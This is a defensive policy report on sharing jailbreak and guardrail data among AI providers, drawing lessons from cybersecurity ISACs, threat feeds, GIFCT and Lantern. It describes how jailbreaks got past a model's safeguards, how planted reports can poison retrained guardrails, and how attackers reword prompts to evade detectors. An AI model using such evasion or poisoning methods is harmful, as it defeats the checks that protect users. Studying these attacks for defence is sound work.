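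| Secure aggregation | The exact total for each group | Attacks that hit many members | Hides which members an attack has hit |
| Private counts of common items | Noisy totals and widely used phrases | Jailbreaks that many people copy | Misses rare and new attacks |
| Trusted analyst | All the text, to the analyst | New techniques and unusual cases | One leak exposes everything |

A pool could combine several of these methods so that it exchanges the most revealing data only when it has a reason to. It would begin with noisy totals for broad groups of triggers. If one group's total rose unexpectedly, members would compare fingerprints from that group alone. Each provider's staff would then read the matching prompts in its own logs, so no text would leave the company that received it.

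This would also raise the share of matches that are real. If one comparison in 100 within the group were with a real variant, and the false match rate stayed at 8.3%, about 10% of matches would be real instead of 0.1%. Prompts in the same group resemble one another, so the false match rate would probably be higher than 8.3%. Providers could measure it on their own triggers before sharing any fingerprints.

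## Acting on a shared warning, and how attackers could exploit it

A matching fingerprint or a rising pooled count gives a provider a lead, but someone at the company still has to decide how to respond. Acting on a mistaken warning can lock out harmless customers, while waiting for certainty lets a real attack continue.

Anthropic faced that decision in June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report and imposed export controls, Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, so the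 bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. By 30 June, 18 days after the suspension, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless coding requests than before, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

### Checking a warning and choosing a response

A provider that receives a warning should first try the attack on its own model and guardrails. If the attack works, analysts can search the logs for earlier uses. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default, so its analysts would miss an attack that ended six weeks before the warning, and they would have no text to search for customers with zero data retention.

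The results of that search should guide the response. The mildest option is monitoring, in which software flags matching requests for analysts but lets them through. If the warning is wrong, this wastes some analyst time, but customers don't notice. Blocking suits indicators that rarely appear in harmless users' requests, such as a phishing domain, and is easy to undo. Retraining the guardrail takes longer, but it helps against a technique that attackers can use with many different requests. If the matches come from a handful of accounts, analysts can review everything those accounts did, including requests that didn't trigger a guardrail.

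The right response to a warning also depends on how much harm the attack could do. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rapid Response* that fixing jailbreaks after discovering them works best when each failure does little damage. A provider can spend a few days watching a jailbreak that produces insults. If it produces instructions for a weapon, the provider would want to block it immediately and accept more false positives while analysts check.

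Afterwards, the provider should tell the sender how many matches it found, how many were real, and how many harmless users its response affected. The sender can then correct or withdraw a bad warning. At present, even an acknowledgement can be hard to get. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that xAI (now SpaceXAI) sent only an automated reply when Barton-Cooper e-mailed it in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests.

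### What a warning should contain

A bare prompt with the label "malicious" would leave the recipient guessing about most of these decisions. A more useful warning might look like this:

| Part | Invented example | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Role-play that disguises requests for malware | Recognise other versions of the attack |
| Evidence | Five working prompts, five harmless look-alikes, and the models tested | Repeat the test and train a guardrail |
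| Severity | 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 | Decide how quickly to act |
| Confidence | 85 out of 100 | Choose between monitoring and blocking |
| Dates | Valid from 3 March to 3 June | Remove the rule when it expires |
| Handling limits | Security staff at member companies only | Decide who may see the prompts |

Expiry dates matter because old rules keep producing false positives after attackers have moved on. If 500 outdated rules each wrongly flag 10 requests a day, the provider gets 5,000 extra false positives a day.

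Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google that covers only hacking-related jailbreaks. Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. Assessors may raise the level set by the total score but not lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level whatever its other scores, so severity can fall as those tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. This would have been alarming in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but would add nothing to existing tools now that every scanner detects it.

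Security teams already have formats for most of this information. The main one is STIX, which the standards body OASIS maintains and last revised in a draft correction, *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025). A STIX indicator contains a pattern to search for, a start date and, optionally, an end date, a confidence score and a label that limits who may see the indicator. Teams can share STIX records through TAXII, a companion protocol in which a server holds collections of records and subscribers' software checks for new ones.

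STIX has no built-in type for prompts, so the threat-intelligence company dogesec created one, called "ai-prompt", which holds only the text. A separate indicator holds the analyst's judgement, so the sender can revise the confidence score without changing the prompt record. A third record links the indicator to an attack technique in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), which catalogues attacks on AI systems and is modelled on ATT&CK. Filigran, which makes the threat-intelligence platform OpenCTI, offers software that imports prompts in much the same form from a shared collection called PromptIntel. Custom types work only if the recipient's software supports them. OASIS's *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025) is a draft policy for such additions.

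MISP, an open-source sharing platform that began in 2011, is more flexible about unfamiliar types. It packages each event as a single structured text record, according to IETF's *MISP core format* (2023). Related facts within an event are grouped into an "object", and the MISP project notes that servers can exchange objects even when the receiving server lacks the object's template. One template describes prompts to AI chatbots, with fields for the model used and the quality of its answers.

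These formats can deliver a prompt, but dogesec acknowledges that exact-text patterns in STIX miss reworded versions, just as hashes do. Recipients would do better to use the prompts as training examples for a guardrail.

### How few examples a guardrail needs

Peng and colleagues showed in 2024 that one example of a jailbreak strategy can be enough to adapt a defence to it. They gave each defence one or a few successful examples of six published strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests. The best of the five defences retrained a guardrail, Llama Guard 2, on these imitations and on harmless conversations.

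With one example per strategy, the success rate of further attacks fell by an average of 99.6% across three models. The success rate of altered versions of the strategies, which the guardrail had not seen, fell by 93.6%. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when the guardrail had the full set of them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. A simpler defence, which used text patterns to filter prompts, also did well against the original strategies but much less well against the altered ones.

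These results suggest that a pool would help with retraining mainly by delivering the first example sooner, since hundreds more would add little. But the experiment began after someone had recognised the jailbreak, and recognising it may be the slowest step. The experiment also used altered attacks prepared in advance, so nobody was searching for weaknesses in the retrained guardrail.

Later systems also try to find new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 12% to 50% of prompts disguised in three unfamiliar ways. AdaptiveGuard looks for prompts unlike its training data and retrains on them. It needed a median of two updates to block a new attack. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches public datasets and research papers for new jailbreaks every week or month, as the user chooses. It can learn only about published attacks,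 whereas a pool could circulate attacks before anyone publishes them.

The best evidence from a working product comes from the Chinese security company Sangfor. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has updated its guardrail since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless, and software checks the results and retrains the guardrail. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when people did most of the work. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the prompt-writing models handled badly.

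The harmless examples matter as much as the attacks. Before one update, Sangfor's guardrail caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but blocked 67% of harmless ones. Afterwards, it caught 98% of the harmful prompts and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. A provider that has already dealt with an attack knows which innocent requests resemble it, so including some in its warning could help others avoid blocking similar requests.

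Sangfor's method suggests that pooling could also help providers find harmful subjects nobody has named yet. The software looks for conversations unlike anything in the training data, groups similar ones, and alerts staff once a group reaches 30. A provider that sees two such conversations a day would need 15 days to reach 30, while five such providers pooling their data would need three. But the guardrail let these conversations through, so a pool that collected only triggers would never receive them. Ming and colleagues found a similar gap in AdaptiveGuard, which never adapted to two new kinds of misinformation because the prompts looked ordinary.

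### Why a warning may not transfer

A jailbreak that works on one model can fail on another. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, one of the six strategies worked on the two smaller models but never on GPT-4o. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Models differ in what their developers trained them to refuse. They also differ in what they can understand, so a request in an obscure code won't work on a model that can't read the code.

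Guardrails differ at least as much. Ming and colleagues tested several on the same new threats and scored each with F1, where 100 is perfect:

| Guardrail | Requests in classical Chinese | Misinformation that could cause physical harm | Help with gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 93 | 55 | 63 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 89 | 89 | 84 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 59 | 67 | 29 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 40 | 64 | 9 |

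A provider using Qwen3Guard could probably ignore a warning about classical Chinese, while one using ShieldGemma would need to act. The ranking of guardrails changes with the threat, so one guardrail's results can't be used to judge another. Ming and colleagues attribute part of the gap to language, because LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma are built mainly around English.

The right response to a shared warning also depends on the recipient's usual traffic. A prompt asking for all stored customer records is alarming in a public chatbot but routine in a company's own database tool.

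### False reports and floods

Attackers could also target the pool itself without joining it, because anyone with an account can send prompts that trigger guardrails. If members automatically turned triggers into blocking rules, an attacker could influence what those rules block, for example to cut off a competitor's customers. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that as few as 18 planted reports, about 1% of the training data, could make a retrained guardrail block up to 100% of certain harmless requests or miss up to 96% of certain attacks.

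A planted report can contain a working jailbreak, so members should not only check that the jailbreak works but also test the retrained guardrail on ordinary traffic before using it. This delays the update, and a general test may miss damage confined to one narrow subject. Sangfor keeps a person at the start of its process, partly to make it harder to poison. Two hours per threat seems manageable, but the workload would grow quickly if a pool sent dozens of warnings a day.

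Another safeguard is to act only when two members confirm a warning. The delay depends on what counts as confirmation. Having the second member repeat the test may take a few hours, while waiting for its own alarm may take weeks. In the earlier example of a campaign against five providers, the first daily alarm came after about 10 days on average, and another provider's alarm would take about 13 more. A second member would never see a campaign against a single provider. Two sightings would also be weak evidence if the attacker had sent the same prompts to both members.

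The pool could also give more weight to contributors whose past warnings proved correct. This would make it harder for a newcomer to cause damage, but a small provider with an urgent warning would start with no reputation. An attacker might also earn trust with accurate but unimportant reports, or take over a trusted member's account. Popularity, which GuardrailAgent uses as a rough sign of a dataset's quality, is even weaker protection because people can inflate download counts.

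False reports can delay work on real ones even when nobody believes them. Suppose a team that can investigate eight reports a day receives eight real ones and 92 plausible fakes. Investigating them all takes more than 12 days, and if the team works in random order, a real report waits about six days on average. Limiting how many reports each member may send would shorten the queue but could also hold back a member under heavy attack. Sorting by claimed severity would encourage attackers to exaggerate, so someone has to check those claims first.

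### Signed feeds

Members also need to know that a warning really comes from the pool. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a signed feed for prompt-shield, an open-source prompt injection detector. When the paper first appeared in April 2026, Munirathinam knew of no other signed feed of this kind for language models.

A single named publisher issues the feed and signs each release with a private key kept on a computer that is never connected to the network. A content delivery network, which stores copies on many servers, then distributes the release. Each user's copy of prompt-shield contains the matching public key and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the release has changed. An attacker who breaks into the distribution servers can't produce a valid signature, because the private key isn't stored there.

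Offline signing takes more work than letting a server sign automatically, which could delay an urgent warning. To replace a key, the publisher puts a new public key in the next version of prompt-shield. If someone stole the old private key, users who had not yet updated would keep accepting releases forged with it. Everyone also depends on one publisher. A signature proves only who issued a release, so if the publisher accepts a false report, the resulting release will still have a valid signature.

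### Leaks

Signing doesn't keep a feed secret, and attackers can read a public feed as easily as defenders can. A warning with working prompts would be valuable to them, especially if some members had not yet fixed the problem. Anthropic's severity scale gives a technique zero for ease of discovery if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the full score if it is already public, so a leak could raise the severity rating of the same jailbreak.

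Tiered access reduces this risk. Providers whose models are vulnerable would get the full prompts, other members would get a description, and the public would get neither until later. But a provider can't always tell whether its model is vulnerable without trying the prompts. Small companies would probably end up in the lower tiers, though they may have the weakest guardrails and the most to gain from the details.

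The pool could also delay publication until members have had time to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software vulnerabilities, has worked in a similar way since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Traditional embargoes last a few months, but AI providers could manage with much shorter ones if retraining takes a day, or even the 18 days of the Fable 5 case. Until an embargo ends, companies outside the pool remain exposed without knowing it.

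Too much secrecy can also stop warnings from reaching the right people. Researchers who join Anthropic's or OpenAI's bounty programmes for biological and chemical risks must sign confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on that company's model. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 expressly allows such sharing.

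### Attackers who adapt

A warning may not work for long, even if it is true and stays secret. GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic says this shifts the burden of detection back onto defenders, who may need longer to write a new rule than attackers need to get around it. The same could happen with prompts, since an attacker whose request is blocked knows to try another.

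Munirathinam tested this on a small scale. One of prompt-shield's detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks, but it caught none after a tester who knew how it worked rewrote them. In a separate test against another detector, that detector alone caught none of the 20 rewritten attacks, while the combined system caught them all. Combining detectors helps because an attacker has to get past all of them, but their false positives can add up. The combined system wrongly flagged 2 of 20 harmless business documents.

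Providers can also give attackers less to learn from. They can monitor an account quietly while they work out how far the campaign extends, then close all the campaign's accounts together. But this lets the attacker keep using the service in the meantime, which is hard to justify if people are being hurt. Providers can leave out the reason for a block, but then harmless users blocked by mistake won't know what went wrong or how to appeal. Or they can act on things that are harder to change than wording, such as payment details, though several companies banning the same customer may raise a competition problem.

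Speed matters most when a fix blocks only the version of an attack that the provider has already seen. If an attacker needs one hour to find a new wording and the provider needs 16 hours to retrain its guardrail, the attacker has a working prompt for 16 of every 17 hours. If the retrained guardrail also blocks most variants, as it did in Peng and colleagues' experiment, the attacker might need 16 hours to find another working prompt, and would have one only half the time.

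## What cybersecurity sharing centres and threat feeds have achieved

Banks, hospitals and security companies have exchanged warnings about hackers for more than 25 years. They have faced most of the problems that a pool of AI guardrail data would face, including false reports, outdated rules and members who use more information than they contribute.

### How an ISAC works

ISACs began with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which US President Bill Clinton signed in May 1998 to address attacks on essential services such as power, banking and telecommunications. Private companies owned most of these systems, so the government often learned of an attack only if the company reported it. The directive encouraged industry to set up a centre to collect and analyse such reports, but each industry built its own. The financial sector opened FS-ISAC in 1999, and the health sector's centre, now called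 Health-ISAC, followed in 2010.

Suppose a bank receives a phishing e-mail that leads to a fake login page. Its security team sends the page's domain and the sender's address to the bank's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), with or without the bank's name. The ISAC's analysts check the report, compare it with others and send a warning to the members. Another bank can then block the domain and search its own e-mail logs. Each warning carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of rules for who may see shared information. Red warnings are only for the people who received them. Recipients may share amber warnings within their organisation and with clients who need them, green warnings with the wider security community, and clear warnings with anyone. Nothing technical stops a member from forwarding an amber warning too widely, so the system depends on trust and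 the threat of expulsion. Members pay annual fees, which generally rise with their size.

Criminals tend to try the same fraud on one bank after another, and many banks have large security teams that can use a list of domains with no further context. Health-ISAC's members include drug companies, medical device makers and hospitals with few security staff, so more of them need an explanation of what a warning means for them.

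The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, started the US government's own feed, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), in 2016 under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. AIS is free, removes contributors' names and passes indicators from machine to machine in real time. It combines indicators from all industries. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the department's inspector general, reports that some users avoid uncategorised data and prefer feeds made for their own sector.

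### How much threat feeds capture

ISACs keep most of their exchanges private, so researchers have mainly studied feeds they could subscribe to. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of IP addresses and 8 of file hashes over nearly eight months. The feeds included free lists, paid services and data from Facebook's ThreatExchange, through which hundreds of organisations share indicators.

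The feeds had little in common. Of the addresses listed for scanning the internet for weak points, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for password guessing and over 97% for spam, malware and the other categories. Such low overlap could be useful, because each extra feed adds something new, but it could also mean that every feed misses nearly everything.

To find out, the researchers used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million internet addresses that are almost all unused. A machine that contacts many of them is probably scanning the whole internet. The telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months. Combining the scan feeds helped, but together they listed less than 2% of those addresses. Even among scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds listed only about 10%.

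The feeds also contained obvious mistakes. Of the 47 address feeds, 21 listed addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox. A company that automatically blocked every address on those lists would have cut its staff off from services they use every day.

Expensive feeds had the same gaps. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared feeds from two market leaders. Such vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 hacking groups that both vendors tracked, on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second listed it on average more than a month after the first, though this figure comes from only 44 cases.

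Overlap can give a rough estimate of coverage, in the way that biologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Over several months of 2018, vendor 2 listed 13% of vendor 1's indicators, and vendor 1 listed 1.3% of vendor 2's. If the two found attacks independently, those percentages would be their coverage rates, and a customer who bought both would get:

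combined coverage = 1 − (1 − 0.13) × (1 − 0.013) ≈ 14%

The true figure may be higher, because the vendors watch different customers' networks and tend to see different attacks. But they can't both see most attacks, or their lists would overlap far more.

Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat feeds and found that they cared more about saving analysts' time than about missed attacks. They liked small, carefully selected feeds because these produced fewer false alarms. A team leader at an oil and gas company said that information often arrived earlier from other companies in the industry than from paid vendors. This is only one person's experience, but it supports the idea behind ISACs.

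Newer studies suggest that timeliness depends on what people share and who maintains it. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 6 million STIX records from ten public sources. About 72% of malicious web addresses were shared on or before the day they appeared on VirusTotal, which checks files and links with dozens of security scanners. Malware signatures arrived much later. Only 0.09% of the indicators included a rule that software could use to detect an attack, so recipients had to write most detection rules themselves.

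*Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) examined shared rules for recognising malware. Carefully maintained vendor collections carried new rules on the day they were written, while one collection of more than 2.4 million rules was on average 3,021 days behind, or over eight years. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that looks for indicators on social media. Of the 1,126 indicators that also appeared on six public feeds, the system found 18.7% first, and the feeds were at least as early for the rest.

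### A volunteer pool with 4,000 members

If each feed captures so few threats, a much larger community might capture more. In March 2020, a security specialist founded one such community, the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, to collect domains that criminals were using to exploit the pandemic. Anyone could join, and within three months it had over 4,000 members. It published its findings as a free blocklist. For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the coalition and tracked what it produced.

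The coalition admitted 738 people to the group where members submitted indicators, but only 47 of them submitted any. Ten people accounted for 90% of the submissions. Most of the blocklist came from security companies.

Only 5.14% of the domains that the coalition's volunteers submitted reached its blocklist. To avoid false positives, the coalition automatically accepted a domain only if at least ten of VirusTotal's scanners already flagged it as malicious. A small team of volunteers reviewed domains with four to nine detections, but probably couldn't keep up. The rule kept mistakes rare. When the researchers visited 250 newly listed domains, they judged only three to be legitimate. But the rule also excluded new threats that most scanners did not yet detect, which the coalition had been set up to catch. By July, only 2.6% of the domains that had appeared on the list contained a word related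 to COVID-19, fewer than contained "whatsapp".

The blocklist was still of some use. Browsers were already warning users about 58.4% of its domains, or the companies that manage domains had already acted against them, before the coalition listed them. The coalition added most on COVID-19 domains, the new threat it was founded to track. The figure there was only 25.1%, so about three quarters of those listings gave users protection that these defences had not yet provided. When Quad9, a service that blocks access to malicious domains, began using the list in May 2020, its coverage of the listed domains rose from as low as 30% to almost all of them.

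### How the federal programme lost its members

AIS had the opposite design, with a government operator and automatic exchange, but it also came to depend on a few contributors. DHS OIG gives these totals, which count defensive measures along with indicators:

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
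| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation halved in 2021, a year before the volume of shared indicators collapsed. The auditors blame CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep members. The volume collapsed because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing. The agency had security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, which covers the previous audit.

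The recovery in 2024 also came from one participant. A cybersecurity platform joined that March and began passing on indicators from its own customers. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, AIS would have shared:

4.96 million × 0.11 + 5.32 million × 0.17 ≈ 1.45 million

That is well above the 2023 total but far below 10.3 million. The official total also adds the two collections together, so it counts an indicator twice if it went into both. Since the platform put more than 4 million into each, the number of distinct indicators may be little more than half the total.

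None of these figures show whether AIS stopped attacks. CISA officials told the auditors that participants minded the volume less than the difficulty of finding what was relevant to them. According to MeriTalk, an earlier audit also found that CISA needed to provide more context. CISA has since added a score that helps participants filter out doubtful indicators. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views and heard from ten, all private organisations. Those they interviewed found AIS useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, and CISA agreed to review whether it was worth keeping.

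### Why members hold back

Contributors spend time and take on risk when they share, while the benefit goes to others. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations who regularly produce shared warnings. The work they described was mostly manual and involved pulling the attacker's traces out of noisy logs, removing sensitive details and converting the result into the right format. Seventeen of the 18 named the risk of exposing sensitive information as a problem. The paper also cites a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared what they learned.

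Language models may reduce the work of finding identifying details in incident reports. When Vasan and colleagues told three recent models to prioritize privacy, the models found nearly all the details that the researchers had planted. But the models were poor at judging which details recipients would need, so an analyst still had to check the result.

In 2003, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed how firms could free-ride on information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) by taking information without contributing any. In their two-firm model, each firm's protection depends on its own security spending and on what it learns from the other. Sharing lets both firms reach the same protection for less money, but each can save even more by free-riding.

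A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each of two firms wants 100 units of protection, and half of what one firm's spending achieves would also protect the other if shared:

protection = own spending + 0.5 × the other firm's spending, if it shares

| | Firm A spends | Firm B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 100 | 100 |
| Both share | 67 | 67 |
| Only B shares | 50 | 100 |

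If both firms share, each spends 67 and gets the other 33 of the 100 it needs from its partner's spending. If A stops sharing, B has to spend 100 again, while A needs to spend only 50 because half of B's spending still protects it. B has no reason to accept this for long, and once it stops sharing too, both spend 100 again. In the full model, sharing can also raise or lower the level of protection that firms choose.

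The usual remedy is to exclude firms that don't contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies with 33 members when Bouwman and colleagues described it, exchanges reports before publication, and members are expected to contribute in return for what they receive. In the example, A would save 17 in the first year by withholding its information. If B noticed and retaliated, A would pay 33 more every year than when both were sharing. Excluding firms that don't contribute also keeps out small firms with little to offer. The COVID-19 coalition admitted everyone, and its size may have discouraged contributions, since members could not know who would read or sell their reports.

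Members also contribute more when it takes no extra effort. The platform that revived AIS passed on its customers' indicators as they came in, and the coalition's two heaviest contributors submitted domains on a fixed schedule. Limiting who receives the data helps too, because some federal bodies would share only with other federal bodies or within their own sector, according to CISA officials.

### What carries over to AI guardrails

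A pool of the largest AI providers would have few members, which makes free-riding easier to control. Five companies can see who contributes and stop sending warnings to one that doesn't. But removing a company's name from a record would do little to hide its identity, because each member would know the record came from one of four others. If one provider supplied most of the records and then left, the pool would suddenly lose most of its information, as AIS did in 2022.

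Overlap between AI providers could be much higher than the few percent that the two paid vendors had in common, because when a jailbreak spreads online, people may try the same text on every major chatbot. Hackers can use different domains and internet addresses against each victim, which helps explain why threat feeds overlap so little. Nobody has published a measurement of the overlap between AI providers, and a low figure would not show whether they faced different attackers or were all missing most of the attacks.

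The COVID-19 coalition's experience is a reason not to require several members' guardrails to flag a prompt before the pool circulates it, since that rule would reject new jailbreaks that only one guardrail had caught. Testing the reported jailbreak is a better check. Domains are harder to test because a phishing site may be offline by the time anyone visits. When the researchers visited those 250 newly listed domains within four hours of listing, 71% were already unavailable.

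A centre devoted to AI, such as the AI-ISAC that the US government has proposed, would also avoid some of the irrelevant data that discouraged people from using AIS. But its warnings wouldn't necessarily be useful. If it measured success by the number of prompts exchanged, one new contributor could multiply the total, as happened with AIS in 2024. A better measure would be the number of attacks that members found only because of a warning.

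The clearest disadvantage is that attackers can reword a prompt faster than they can set up a new domain. Jin and colleagues found that most web addresses were shared the same day, but even that might be too slow for exact copies of prompts. Warnings about techniques would stay useful longer, but someone must first identify and describe the technique, and feeds have been weakest at this kind of analysis.

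Guardrails are also secret, so AI providers would have to exchange examples and each retrain its own guardrail, whereas security companies can publish a malware rule that works on any customer's files. Reporting a jailbreak that got past a guardrail could also embarrass the provider, because the report tells competitors exactly where its product failed. A bank that reports a phishing e-mail reveals little about its defences to other banks.

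## What abuse-sharing coalitions of online platforms have achieved

Cybersecurity centres mostly share signs of outsiders breaking into a network. Social networks, game companies and file hosts also share signs of abuse by their own users, which is closer to AI misuse. The company has to judge what a customer wrote or uploaded, and a mistake can lead to that customer losing their account. The two main schemes are the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which covers terrorist content, and Lantern, which covers the sexual exploitation of children.

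### GIFCT's hash database

Four companies founded GIFCT in 2017, and it is now an independent nonprofit. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the organization had 39 members at the end of 2025 and a database of about 2.4 million hashes. Members added about 123,500 of those hashes during the year.

A member that finds a terrorist video uploads a hash of it to the database, with labels describing the content but without the video or any user data. Other members regularly check their own services for matches. Each company decides what to do about a match under its own rules, and nothing is removed automatically. Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. GIFCT (2025) listed 24 companies and services that had connected or were connecting to it.

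Under GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), content qualifies for the hash-sharing database if it comes from a group on the United Nations sanctions list, comes from the perpetrator of an attack that triggered GIFCT's incident procedure, or meets criteria based on the content itself. Those criteria cover attackers' manifestos and branded terrorist publications.

At the end of 2024, the database's 2.3 million hashes represented only about 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents. Members use several kinds of hash, and people also edit videos to get past the filters. About 13% of the hashes carried the label of a particular attack, and 40% of those concerned a killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022, which the attackers had filmed:

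2.3 million × 0.13 × 0.40 ≈ 120,000 hashes

GIFCT doesn't say how many of these were edited copies, but it describes continued attempts to upload new versions. A list of exact prompts would work much worse, because prompts are even easier to alter.

GIFCT created its incident procedure in 2019, after a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. During an attack, GIFCT's staff send members what they know through a central channel. If the attacker has released or streamed a video, members can also add hashes under a label for that event. GIFCT used the procedure 7 times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025. It also made the procedure more flexible in 2025, so the number of attacks didn't necessarily double.

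GIFCT's account of the database for 2024 doesn't include the number of posts members removed because of a match. Outsiders can see that the database is large and that companies keep adding to it, but not how effective it is.

### One signal's path through Lantern

The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation, launched Lantern in August 2023 after a two-year pilot. Participants share "signals" such as hashes, web addresses and keywords. Unlike GIFCT's database, Lantern also accepts usernames and e-mail addresses.

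A case in Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* began when Meta found someone in Brazil who appeared to be distributing child sexual abuse material. Meta reported the case to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, and uploaded several signals to Lantern, including a link to the file-hosting service MEGA.

Before uploading a signal, a company must review the activity by hand. The signal must concern a breach of the company's rules against child sexual exploitation, and sharing it must be lawful, necessary, proportionate and consistent with the company's published privacy policy. The company then adds at least one tag from an agreed list, a severity rating and a note on whether it has reviewed the material, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

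MEGA's staff opened the link, confirmed what it contained, disabled it and closed four associated accounts. They then found more related accounts and uploaded those to Lantern. MEGA could verify this signal easily because it hosted the file. MEGA based its decision on its own review, as Lantern requires.

Shared signals can help a company recognise abuse in activity that looks ordinary. Using signals from Meta, the payments company Block found 18 Cash App accounts that it connected with suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. The payments alone would have been hard to recognise. AI providers face a similar problem when each of a user's requests looks harmless, and another company's knowledge of that user could help them.

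To join Lantern, a company must show that it has staff trained to investigate signals and a privacy policy that tells users how it shares their data. It then signs a legal agreement with the other participants and completes training and a compliance review every year. One of the 26 companies enrolled in 2024 couldn't meet the requirements and left. Governments, police, charities and researchers can't join. Banks and payment companies can receive signals but not contribute them.

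### More signals, fewer banned accounts

Lantern publishes something GIFCT does not, which is how often participants acted on what they received:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting results | 10 | 26 |
| New signals | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Account details among them | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Keywords and AI prompts among them | 367 | 32,729 |
| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
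| Web addresses removed or blocked | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content removed | 7,048 | 17,778 |

The number of signals more than tripled, while the number of accounts that companies acted against fell by 69%. One likely reason is that participants shared 87% fewer account details, which point directly to a user. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse that decline. It also warns that companies have changed how they record results. It doesn't break the totals down by company, so a change at one large platform could explain much of the fall.

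A small trial suggests how useful a well-targeted signal can be. One platform noticed offenders telling people to contact them under particular usernames on a second platform. It sent the usernames to that platform, which investigated and acted against 73.5% of them. The Tech Coalition doesn't say how many usernames there were. In the pilot with banks and payment companies, 1,935 signals supported 108 investigations, or about one for every 18 signals, according to the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*. The two results aren't directly comparable because an investigation is not the same as a ban, but the first trial sent confirmed accounts to the one company that could check them.

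The Tech Coalition counts only actions taken by companies other than the one that uploaded the signal, and says that sharing made them possible. Companies might have found some of the accounts without sharing, perhaps a few weeks later. In one case, signals from Meta matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed, as well as some they had missed. The Tech Coalition plans to start recording matches to accounts already removed, which would help show how much Lantern adds. It also wants participants to share more recent events, because companies have often already dealt with older ones.

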